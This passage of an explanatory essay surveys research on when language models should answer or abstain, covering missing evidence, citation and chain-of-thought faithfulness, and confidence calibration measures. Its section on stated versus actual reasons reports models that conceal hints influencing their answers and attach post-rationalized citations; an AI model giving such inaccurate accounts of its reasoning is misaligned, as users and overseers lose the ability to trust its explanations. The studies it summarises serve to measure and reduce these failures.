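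Baidya supposes that the risk of a wrong answer rises with this share, but does not test this statistically. A simple count is also rather crude, because missing facts don't all matter equally. Learning that the patient takes stiripentol and clobazam lowers the maximum dose by about a third, while another missing fact might not change it.

The experiments used 900 questions, divided equally among the three actions. A standard retrieval system chose the right action 34% of the time, about as often as someone choosing at random, because it answered most questions whichever action was right. After Baidya improved the search in several ways, the system still chose correctly 34% of the time, and its hallucination rate rose from 42.7% to 51.7%. The improved search had found more text that looked relevant but lacked the fact needed to answer. Adding explicit checks before the model could answer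 lowered the hallucination rate to 33.8%, although the system still recognised only 13.3% of the questions on which it should have abstained.

Training a model to choose the action worked better. On a separate test, the trained model recognised 58.1% of the questions that called for abstention, but only a quarter of those that came in the middle of a conversation, partly because its input was too short to hold the earlier turns. When asked for Iceland's GDP, the system had data on the country's location and its nickname, "land of fire and ice". It treated this as sufficient and invented a figure. All these tests used one small model with seven billion parameters, so the exact rates probably don't apply to the largest current systems.

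### Evidence the system may not see

Sometimes the missing document exists, but access rules keep it from the system. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) studies this situation with 72 artificial business tasks, each with six documents. In one task, a system must recommend whether a company should go ahead with a deal involving Westbridge MedTech. The documents it can open support proceeding with caution, but a restricted annex reveals an uninsured liability, and anyone who read it would recommend blocking the deal.

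The cautious recommendation is false, like the dose from the misprinted guideline, but unlike the dose it is not justified, because it does not fit all the system's evidence. It ignores a note in one of the visible documents that restricted material has been left out. The rules for this task require the system to withhold its recommendation and report that the liability annex is missing. In other tasks the system may give a partial answer, as long as it reports the gap.

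Tallam measures how often a system that is missing important evidence gives an answer that looks complete and doesn't correctly report the gap. A simple program that always answers from the visible documents does this every time. In preliminary tests on business deals, Claude Haiku did it in six of the 21 tasks with missing evidence (28.6%) and GPT-4o in one, while Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and a small Llama model did it in none. None of the five models did it in a second set of tasks, about audits. In a third set, about security incidents, Haiku made the opposite mistake and withheld 21.4% of the partial answers it could properly have given.

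These numbers are small and come from tidy, invented files. In a real company, the visible folder might contain no hint that an annex exists. A recommendation without caveats could then be justified, even if the deal turned out badly.

### Does the source support the claim?

Citations seem to solve much of this problem by letting the user check the sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three things to check: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. For example, a real but small trial in healthy adults might support a claim about a drug's safety and still be a poor basis for treating a child.

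Models often get the details of their references wrong. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references on orthopaedic questions with the records in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found every detail correct in only 49.34% of them. The rest ranged from references with small typing errors to substantially wrong ones. The study did not check whether the papers supported the claims, so the share of references that a doctor could use may be even lower.

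Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, automated the second check with a procedure called SourceCheckup. They had GPT-4 write a question from each of 1,200 pages from the Mayo Clinic, the medical reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum. Five leading models of early 2024 answered the questions and cited sources. GPT-4 then split the replies into single statements and checked each against every source in the same reply, passing it if at least one source supported it. On a sample of 284 statement-source pairs, GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time.

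Depending on the model, between about 50% and 90% of replies contained at least one statement that none of their sources supported. The models without web access often cited pages that did not exist, and only 40–70% of their links worked. GPT-4 with web search did not have that problem, but about 30% of its statements were still unsupported, and nearly half its replies contained at least one such statement. An unsupported statement may be true, but the cited page gives a reader no reason to believe it.

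More recent models are better at finding sources than at representing them accurately. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or standard test, of 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Except in programming, the models being tested had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge looked up the source and read its full text where possible.

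Fan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In a reference failure, the source does not exist or the model gets its details wrong. In a content-grounding failure, the source does not support what the model attributes to it. For example, one model described SimpleQA, a set of test questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists, but it requires questions whose answers do not change over time. Fan and colleagues' benchmark counts a claim as hallucinated if either failure occurs, so a true claim with the wrong source also counts.

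The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2%, compared with 60.0% for the same model without search. (The average combines shares of claims in three subjects with the share of whole replies in programming, where the judge looked for invented packages and functions.) The results on research papers show how much search helped with each kind of failure:

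| Model | Web search | Reference failures | Content-grounding failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, few references were wrong, but many claims still went beyond their sources. Fan and colleagues explain that a paper's title is widely available online, while its details are often only in the full text, frequently in a PDF that the models could not open from a link. A model could therefore confirm that a paper existed without reading the part it cited.

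The questions were deliberately hard, many of them about little-known papers, and newer models have since appeared, so these rates don't show how often current models err in ordinary use. The judge also makes mistakes. In a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with two human readers on 87.9% of content-grounding verdicts, while the readers agreed with each other on 92.5%. An error of that size could noticeably change the 30% figure but could hardly account for all of it.

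### Was the source used?

A source can fully support a claim without having influenced the answer. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model could produce "Berlin" from its weights and then attach a document that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this **post-rationalization**. They count a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. The third condition applies the basing relation to citations.

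The experiment used Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to answer with citations. The researchers first collected its answers to ordinary questions. They then took a short phrase to which the model had attached a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to a different document, where it stood alone and supported nothing. They asked the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered document.

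Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had rated it relevant but not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The model apparently often chose citations by looking for matching words.

The 57% figure is the share of planted documents that were cited, and the planting was designed to cause errors. It doesn't measure how many citations in normal use are post-rationalized, so the abstract overstates the result when it says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. Choosing a citation for its wording also doesn't prove that the answer came from the model's weights. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one model and that settling the question would require examining its internal workings.

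A more direct test would be to change the dose in a copy of the guideline from 26 mg to 24 mg. If the assistant then answers "24 mg", its answer depends on the page. If it still answers "26 mg", the result is harder to interpret, because the original answer may have rested on both the page and the weights, and the model may have used only the weights when the two disagreed. That could be sensible if the page contained a misprint.

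A citation added after an answer is produced can still be useful to someone who reads the source. Lehrer's lawyer may believe his client is innocent because of the cards, but a jury can believe it because of his argument. A doctor who opens the cited guideline and finds 26 mg has a good basis for the dose, however the assistant arrived at its answer. If she sees the link but doesn't open it, she is relying on the assistant to have used the page properly, and a post-rationalized citation gives her no reason to think it did.

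### Stated reasons and actual reasons

A model's explanation of its own answer raises the same problem. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), that process is difficult to observe directly, so testers usually look for inconsistent behaviour. For example, a model might argue fluently for "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and do the same when asked whether the second is longer than the first. At least one of those arguments is wrong, and the contradiction suggests that the model may have fitted its arguments to the answer "yes".

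Another method is to edit the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them or reworded them. If inserting a mistake into a step doesn't change the final answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. Such research suggests that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a single score for a model can be misleading.

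Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, tested whether models mention hints that influence their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very probably influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In the rest, the models gave only other reasons for the option.

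There is evidence of some improvement. *Lie to Me* reports a test in which three reasoning models, trained to think at length before answering, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training. But the test used only hints that appealed to the user's opinion, on a single set of exam questions. The review also cites work suggesting that a model's private draft may be more faithful than the explanation it shows the user. Other researchers found that models can appear faithful while leaving out factors that influenced their answers, and that some model families do this much more often than others.

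How much this matters depends on what a person wants from the explanation. If a model gives an arithmetic proof, she can check each line, and a valid proof justifies the result even if the model first reached it some other way. But when a model explains why a patient should not have surgery, each reason may be true, and the conclusion still depends on how the reasons weigh against each other and whether any are missing. A reader who can't judge that herself has to trust that the explanation includes whatever actually led the model to its conclusion, and the experiments with hints give her grounds for doubt.

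The hint can also come from the user. If a doctor writes "I think the maximum is 20 mg, is that right?", the assistant may agree because she suggested it, but then give kidney function as the reason. She would probably take this as a second opinion, though it partly repeats her own. Asking for the maximum dose without suggesting a figure would remove that influence.

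## Measuring a system's confidence

Suppose the doctor asks for the maximum dose without suggesting a figure, and the assistant answers "26 mg" and adds that it is 90% confident. How useful the 90% is to her depends on where it came from and how often answers given with 90% confidence are right. Testers can measure how often such answers are right if they have enough questions with known answers.

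### Two systems with the same accuracy

Two systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 of them right. System A gives every answer a confidence of 70%. System B uses two levels:

| System | Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| B | 90% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| B | 40% | 40 | 16 | 40% |

Both systems are perfectly calibrated, because in every row the confidence equals the share of right answers. But a doctor using B could accept most of the 90% answers and look up the rest, whereas A's confidence doesn't help her choose which answers to check. B's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, a property called **discrimination** that A's confidence lacks.

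The usual measure of calibration is the **expected calibration error** (ECE). A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share right in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

The ECE is zero for both A and B. If B had given confidences of 99% and 80% for the same two groups of answers, the gaps would have been 9 and 40 points, and the ECE would have been 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.214. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out two weaknesses of the measure. It depends on how the tester draws the bins, and a system can push it towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, as A does.

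The **Brier score** needs no bins. It takes the difference between each confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), squares it and averages the results:

Brier score = (1 ÷ number of answers) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. Each of A's 70 right answers adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each of its 30 wrong answers adds 0.49. The total is 21, so A scores 0.21 over its 100 answers. B's total is 54 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 16 × 0.36 + 24 × 0.16 = 15, so it scores 0.15. Exaggerating confidence also worsens the expected score. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.21 for a stated confidence of 70% and 0.25 for 90%. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, although researchers often treat it as a measure of calibration. A system that is right 99 times in 100 and always gives 99% scores about 0.01, even though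 its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

To measure discrimination alone, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A scores 0.5, no better than chance, and B scores 0.79. The overconfident version of B would also score 0.79, because AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. Its Brier score, however, would be 0.22, slightly worse than A's.

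In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found the same combination of overconfidence and useful ranking in a recent OpenAI model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. They asked it to list unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that, by its own estimate, it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model found nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every problem a 50% chance.

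The AUROC was nevertheless 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems on which its confidence was at least 75%, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use these numbers to decide what to try first, but not to estimate the chance of success. The AUROC is a rough figure because there were only nine solutions, five of them in linked groups that shared a method.

### The probabilities of the words

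The simplest confidence signal is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the **tokens** (words or pieces of words) in its answer. If the model gives 0.8 to "26" and then 0.95 to "mg", the whole answer has a probability of 0.76. This takes almost no extra computation, but the developer has to make the probabilities available. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), Anthropic has never made them available for Claude and Google stopped doing so with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so OpenAI's GPT is the only one of the three families that still returns them.

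The product of the token probabilities is the probability of a particular wording. The probability of one answer is split among "26 mg", "26 mg a day" and "The maximum is 26 mg", and longer sentences usually get smaller products. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length, but the average can still be far from how often the answers are correct. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this average to measure the confidence of Llama 3 8B Instruct on a standard set of factual questions. Accuracy tended to rise with confidence, but the ECE was 0.318, and many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

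Early results depended heavily on the form of the question. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were not calibrated on question answering. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got good calibration from much larger models by giving them multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token such as "B" and could be worded only one way. When they replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell.

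### Asking the model for a number

One can also ask the model how confident it is. This works with any chatbot, including those that hide their token probabilities, but the stated confidence is itself generated text and needs testing like any other output.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Someone who guessed at random and always said 25% would expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with honest confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, which put nearly all its answers either near 25% or above 80%. Larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation,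 but that was partly because they got more answers right.

Calibration is much worse on harder questions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which was written to be very difficult, and warned them of heavy penalties for wrong answers. The ECE ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. GPT-4.1 mini stated an average confidence of 91% and had an ECE of 0.84. All ten models had Brier scores above 0.33, so each would have done better by stating 50% confidence every time.

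A model's stated confidence also depends on the wording of the prompt, not only on the evidence. In Hsiao's experiments, models judged whether statements were faithful to a source and gave a confidence for each verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error fell from 8.9% to 3.8% when prompts told it that it had "been consistently overconfident" in the past and asked it to reason before deciding, even though the warning contained no information about the texts.

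Neither token probability nor stated confidence is always the better signal. Zong and colleagues compared them in Llama 3 8B on PopQA, a set of questions with many little-known subjects. Token probabilities had the lower ECE, 0.44 against 0.53, but stated confidence was slightly better at picking out correct answers, though both did poorly. When the researchers kept only the most confident 45% of answers, 57% were wrong if chosen by stated confidence and 61% if chosen by token probability. The balance may be shifting in larger models. Hsiao found that in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, stated confidence held up better than token probabilities on subjective judgements, such as whether a summary was relevant.

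### Repeating the question

A model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question differently each time, and how often its answers agree is a signal of its confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and used the share in the largest group as the confidence. If 35 of 50 answers amount to "26 mg", the confidence is 0.7. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes many times the computation of a single answer and requires a reliable way of telling when two answers mean the same.

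**Semantic entropy** uses the whole spread of answers instead of only the largest group. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, count two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other in the context of the question. They then compute

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

where x is the question, c is one of the meanings, and P(c | x) is the total probability of all the answers with that meaning. If the token probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers can stand in for P(c | x). With ten answers to the question about fenfluramine and natural logarithms, some possible results are:

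| Ten answers | Share in largest group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 26 mg ten times | 1.0 | 0 |
| 26 mg seven times, 20 mg three times | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 26 mg seven times; 20, 17 and 36 mg once each | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| ten different doses | 0.1 | 2.30 |

In the second row the calculation is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3) = 0.61. The second and third rows have the same level of agreement, but entropy is higher in the third because the other answers are scattered. Entropy is not a probability and can exceed 1. It can still rank answers, but checking its calibration requires converting it to a 0-to-1 scale first.

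Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of models and question sets, taking ten answers to each question. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer. A method from Kadavath and colleagues, which shows the model several of its own answers, asks whether one of them is true, and measures the probability the model assigns to "True", scored 0.698. The tests used models from 2023, such as Llama 2. The researchers noticed that the "True" method improved with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller today.

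Grouping by meaning can go wrong. When the researchers asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The program put them in different groups and reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. A more serious limitation is that a model that repeats the same error is scored as confident. The assistant that reads a misprinted guideline will answer "36 mg" ten times out of ten, with an entropy of zero, and a model that has learned a common misconception may be just as consistent. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next.

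### Reading the model's activations

While a model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A tester can train a small classifier to predict from these whether the model will answer correctly. Training requires questions on which someone has already marked the model's answers. Once trained, the classifier still needs access to the model's activations, but the model doesn't have to answer the same question repeatedly.

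Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind to estimate, before a model proposes an answer, the probability that the model "knows" it. The estimate rose when the researchers added a relevant document to a trivia question or a helpful hint to a math problem, although the training had included neither. Such classifiers learn from one collection of questions, and what they learn may not apply to another.

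### What later training does to calibration

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models even though nobody designs it to. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how pretraining scores predictions. Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's answers share a meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model would then predict the training text better if it gave that meaning less probability. Training will probably find this adjustment if it is easy to learn. The explanation requires that the model can predict the spread of its answers before it begins to write, which is easier for a question about a capital city than for a long calculation.

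Over 650 experiments measured calibration in models from four families, on questions from trivia to competition mathematics. Nearly all models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones. Models with further training were often overconfident.

A comparison of three versions of the small model Mistral 7B narrows down the cause of miscalibration. The original model was fairly well calibrated, and it remained so after developers trained it further on example answers, using the same kind of scoring as in pretraining. It was clearly miscalibrated after they then trained it on preferences between pairs of answers.

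Arithmetic suggests why training for reward has this effect. Suppose a model's training supports "26 mg" with 60% probability and "20 mg" with 40%. If the model earns a point for each right answer and nothing otherwise, answering in those proportions earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while always answering "26 mg" earns 0.6. Reward therefore pushes the model to give the same answer every time. Agreement rises to 100%, but the answer is still right only 60% of the time. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) also notes that training with simple right-or-wrong rewards worsens calibration. Such training may also affect how a model handles rephrased questions. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the answers of Llama 2's chat version depended more on the question's wording than the original model's did.

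Step-by-step reasoning disturbs calibration in a different way. When Nakkiran and colleagues had models with only pretraining reason through school mathematics problems, the most common of the 50 answers to each problem was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of them. These models were underconfident, so a user who relied on their agreement scores would have distrusted correct answers.

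Developers can undo some of this damage. Kadavath and colleagues largely restored the calibration of models trained on human ratings by adjusting the temperature, which controls how varied a model's word choices are. Zhang and colleagues changed the reward by subtracting half the squared gap between confidence and outcome. A wrong answer then earns −1.405 points at 90% confidence and −1.045 at 30%. Their full method, which also adjusts the reward for abstaining, reduced the average ECE by 30.8% across two models and three question sets. The effect of later training on calibration therefore depends on what the training rewards.

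Outsiders mostly have to measure the calibration of current commercial models themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### When the questions change

A system that is well calibrated on one set of questions may not be on another. The system that was right on 95% of a test made up mostly of well-documented facts would be perfectly calibrated on that test if it always stated 95% confidence. If half the questions were obscure, its accuracy would fall to 79% and its confidence would be 16 points too high.

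Discrimination gives calibration some protection when the mix of questions changes. Suppose that systems A and B are equally accurate on each kind of question, and that a hospital asks 20 questions of the kind B rates at 90% and 80 of the kind it rates at 40%. Each system then gets 18 + 32 = 50 of the 100 right. B is still calibrated, because 90% and 40% remain the correct figures for the two kinds, but A still gives 70% and is now overconfident. B would lose its calibration too if the questions it rates at 90% became harder, for example because a regulator had revised the doses of several common drugs since the model's training.

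Classifiers trained on activations seem especially prone to doing worse on questions unlike those they were trained on. Kadavath and colleagues trained one only on trivia. It could still separate easier from harder problems in arithmetic, programming and story completion, but its probabilities for them were poorly calibrated. A simpler classifier that Farquhar and colleagues trained on one question set also became worse at detecting errors when tested on others. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it does not learn from answers marked right or wrong.

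The calibration of stated confidence also varies with the questions. In ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact words of well-known books, but slightly underconfident about facts unavailable to it, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. GPT-5 mini had an ECE of 0.17 in Zong and colleagues' experiments on PopQA and 0.58 in Wang and colleagues' experiments on Humanity's Last Exam. The two teams used different prompts, so the questions may not account for the whole difference.

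The main counterevidence comes from purely pretrained models, which stayed calibrated on trivia, obscure facts and mathematics. However, the theory behind that result applies to questions that resemble the training text, and nearly all the assistants people use have had further training.

### Does calibrated confidence justify an answer?

The argument for this view depends on what a system can tell apart. Suppose B can distinguish only two kinds of question. It then cannot separate the 54 right answers in its 90% group from the six wrong ones. Any other number would overstate or understate its evidence, so 90% is the right degree of belief for each answer. An evidentialist can accept this because the confidence fits the evidence, and a reliabilist can accept it because the number matches the reliability of the process. The 90% figure is also more useful to the doctor than an overall error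 rate, because it helps her see whether the system handles her kind of question well.

This shows that the confidence is justified, but not that the answer is. Suppose the assistant has no guideline, guesses "26 mg" with 10% confidence, and is right on one in ten guesses of this kind. Its confidence is correct, but the answer is still a guess. The lottery case suggests that even high confidence, when it is equally accurate, does not by itself justify an answer.

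Another problem is that System A can be calibrated without examining the question. An engineer could measure its accuracy once and program it to print "70%" after every answer, whether or not the dose came from a guideline. If A can't tell these cases apart, 70% is arguably the right number for it. But if its input includes a guideline for some questions and not for others, A is ignoring evidence, as Ingrid did, and its ECE is zero in both situations.

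A defender could therefore demand calibration within every group that the available evidence distinguishes, such as answers with a guideline and answers without one. This would rule out the version of A that ignores its guideline. But it brings back the reference-class problem of where to stop dividing answers into groups. If we stop at groups that differ in the quality of their evidence, we are already using a standard of good evidence, and calibration checks whether the system meets it.

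A justified answer may not need calibrated confidence either. In the hospital with the altered guideline, an assistant that reported 95% confidence would be badly calibrated, but an evidentialist would still call its answers justified. Anyone who equates justification with calibration has to agree with the reliabilist that they are not.

A confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones well may still have little to do with the basis of an answer. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier could have learned how hard a question is in general, instead of whether this model can answer it. They compared two models of similar ability trained on different texts, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. That suggests the signal contains some information about the particular model, though perhaps not much. If a confidence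 of 90% reflects only that questions about common drugs are easy, it is still evidence for the doctor, but only about questions of that kind, and it would be the same if the assistant had failed to find the guideline.

A tester could run a more specific check by removing the guideline and asking again. If the confidence drops, it depended on the document. It should also stay low when an irrelevant document replaces the guideline, which is doubtful given how often models stopped abstaining once they had any text to read. Confidence that passes both tests and is calibrated on the hospital's own questions would give the doctor a reason to believe this particular answer. If the confidence stays at 90% throughout, the model may be relying on its weights, and the doctor would have to open the guideline to check whether it supports the dose.

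## The rule for answering or abstaining

The assistant can also decline to give the doctor a dose. The right choice depends on how likely the dose is to be correct, and on how much harm a wrong dose would do compared with the good a correct one would do.

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs L points, and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is

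c × 1 − (1 − c) × L = c(1 + L) − L

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when

c > L ÷ (1 + L)

The value on the right is the **correctness threshold**. With a penalty of 3, one wrong answer cancels three right ones, so an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

| Penalty for an error | Correctness threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
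| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

Engineers call this Chow's rule. Chow (1957), who was working on machines that read printed characters, gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. His later paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rule for rejecting a character and showed how errors and rejections trade off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not require an exact probability. If the threshold is 75%, the system answers whether its chance of being right is 85% or 95%.

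Suppose systems A and B both get 70 of 100 questions right, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. If they answer everything, each scores 70 − 3 × 30 = −20. Under the rule, A never answers, because its confidence is always 70%, and it scores 0. B answers the 60 questions on which its confidence is 90% and scores 54 − 3 × 6 = 36, an advantage over A that comes entirely from B's discrimination.

The rule also works only if confidence falls on the correct side of the threshold. The overconfident version of B, which gave 99% and 80% to the same two groups of answers, would answer everything and score −20. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed more generally that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. A tester could fix this version of B by raising the threshold to 90%, but she would need enough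 questions with known answers to discover that B is right only 40% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

An answer that passes the threshold is worth giving, but it may still be unjustified, because the threshold depends on the penalty for a wrong answer and justification does not. In a quiz without penalties the threshold is zero, so an assistant with no guideline to consult should guess "26 mg" even at 10% confidence. With a penalty of 99 the threshold is 99%, so an assistant that has read the dose in the current guideline should withhold it at 98% confidence, even though its answer is well founded.

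### Coverage and risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a system that may abstain by two numbers. Its **coverage** is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the cutoff usually lowers both. For system B, the possible combinations include these:

| Questions B answers | Coverage | Risk |
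|---|---|---|
| Those with 90% confidence | 60% | 10% |
| Those and a random half of the others | 80% | 22.5% |
| All | 100% | 30% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives a **risk-coverage curve**. B's curve falls as B answers fewer questions, while A's stays flat at 30% because A cannot identify which answers to drop.

An organisation can set a limit on risk instead of a penalty, and have the system answer as many questions as possible within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model. El-Yaniv and Wiener give a limit of 2% as an example. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) built a version for image classifiers that lets the user choose the limit. A hospital might well find it easier to name an acceptable error rate than to decide how many right answers one wrong answer is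 worth.

A limit of 25% on risk lets in much worse answers than a threshold of 75% does. B's 60 confident answers contain only six errors, so B could add 25 of the answers that it rates at 40% and stay within the limit. It would then be wrong on 21 of 85 questions, or 24.7%. Each of the extra answers is more likely to be false than true, so a doctor could receive an answer that is probably false from a system that is within its limit. With a penalty of 3, the extra answers would reduce B's score from 36 to 1.

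El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked how a system could avoid ever being wrong. Suppose that one of a finite list of candidate rules is perfectly correct, and that the system has seen some examples. If it answers only when every candidate that fits the examples gives the same answer, it will never make an error, and no other strategy that guarantees this can answer more questions. Such answers would be justified on almost any account, since no candidate that fits the evidence contradicts them. But when the list of candidates is infinite, in some cases the system has to reject every question. Open questions put to a language model don't come with a list of candidates, so in practice developers have to accept some errors and choose a cutoff by testing.

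### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, choose the cutoff in a way that guarantees a limit on errors even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. The method has five steps:

1. Collect a **calibration set**, which is a number n of questions with known answers, drawn from the same source as the questions the system will face. Suppose there are 199.
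2. Ask the model each question several times and score how well its answers agree. If seven answers out of ten amount to "26 mg", each of those seven matches six others, so the score is 6 and the system's answer is "26 mg". The model itself can judge which answers match.
3. For each possible cutoff, count how many calibration questions the system would answer wrongly if it abstained whenever the score was below the cutoff.
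4. Choose a tolerated rate α, such as 5%, and take the lowest cutoff at which (wrong answers + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α. With 199 questions, that allows nine wrong answers, since 10 ÷ 200 = 5%.
5. Apply this cutoff to new questions.

The extra 1 in the fourth step counts the next question as an error. With this precaution, the probability of a wrong answer to a new question is at most α. This holds for any model and any score, because a score that separates right from wrong answers poorly only leads to more abstention. In tests with Google's Gemini Pro, the method kept errors within the limit. It abstained less than a method based on token probabilities when answers were long, and about as often when they were short.

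The guarantee requires the new question and the calibration questions to be **exchangeable**, meaning that every order of them was equally likely. If the hospital collects its calibration questions on a general ward but installs the assistant in a clinic for rare epilepsies, the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a cutoff that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give stricter versions that hold with high probability for the set actually drawn.

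The 5% limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains, which a user could easily miss. A system that answered only 100 of 1,000 questions and got 50 wrong would meet the limit, although half its answers were false. Zong and colleagues describe a cutoff rule that instead limits the error rate among the answers given, which is closer to what the doctor wants to know.

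Even that bound would apply to a whole set of answers, so it does not show that any one of them is well founded. A consistent error, such as the misprinted "36 mg", gets the highest possible agreement score and passes any cutoff that lets the system answer at all. The guarantee still holds, because the 5% error rate it allows can include errors like this one.

### Do models follow the rule?

A separate program can apply the rule by comparing the model's confidence with a cutoff, or the model can decide for itself whether to answer. Wang and colleagues tested how well models decide. They told ten models that a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, up to 100, and the reply "ABSTAIN" earned nothing. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, from a set of graduate-level science questions, and from a set of school mathematics problems. The prompt asked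 for a confidence with each answer but did not mention the cutoff.

As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence hardly changed, and neither did their willingness to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, penalties of 10 or more put the threshold at 91% or higher, yet the models went on answering nearly everything. The researchers also calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the rule to its stated confidence. They divided the scores by 1 + L, so that the worst possible result is close to −1 and always abstaining scores 0:

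| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
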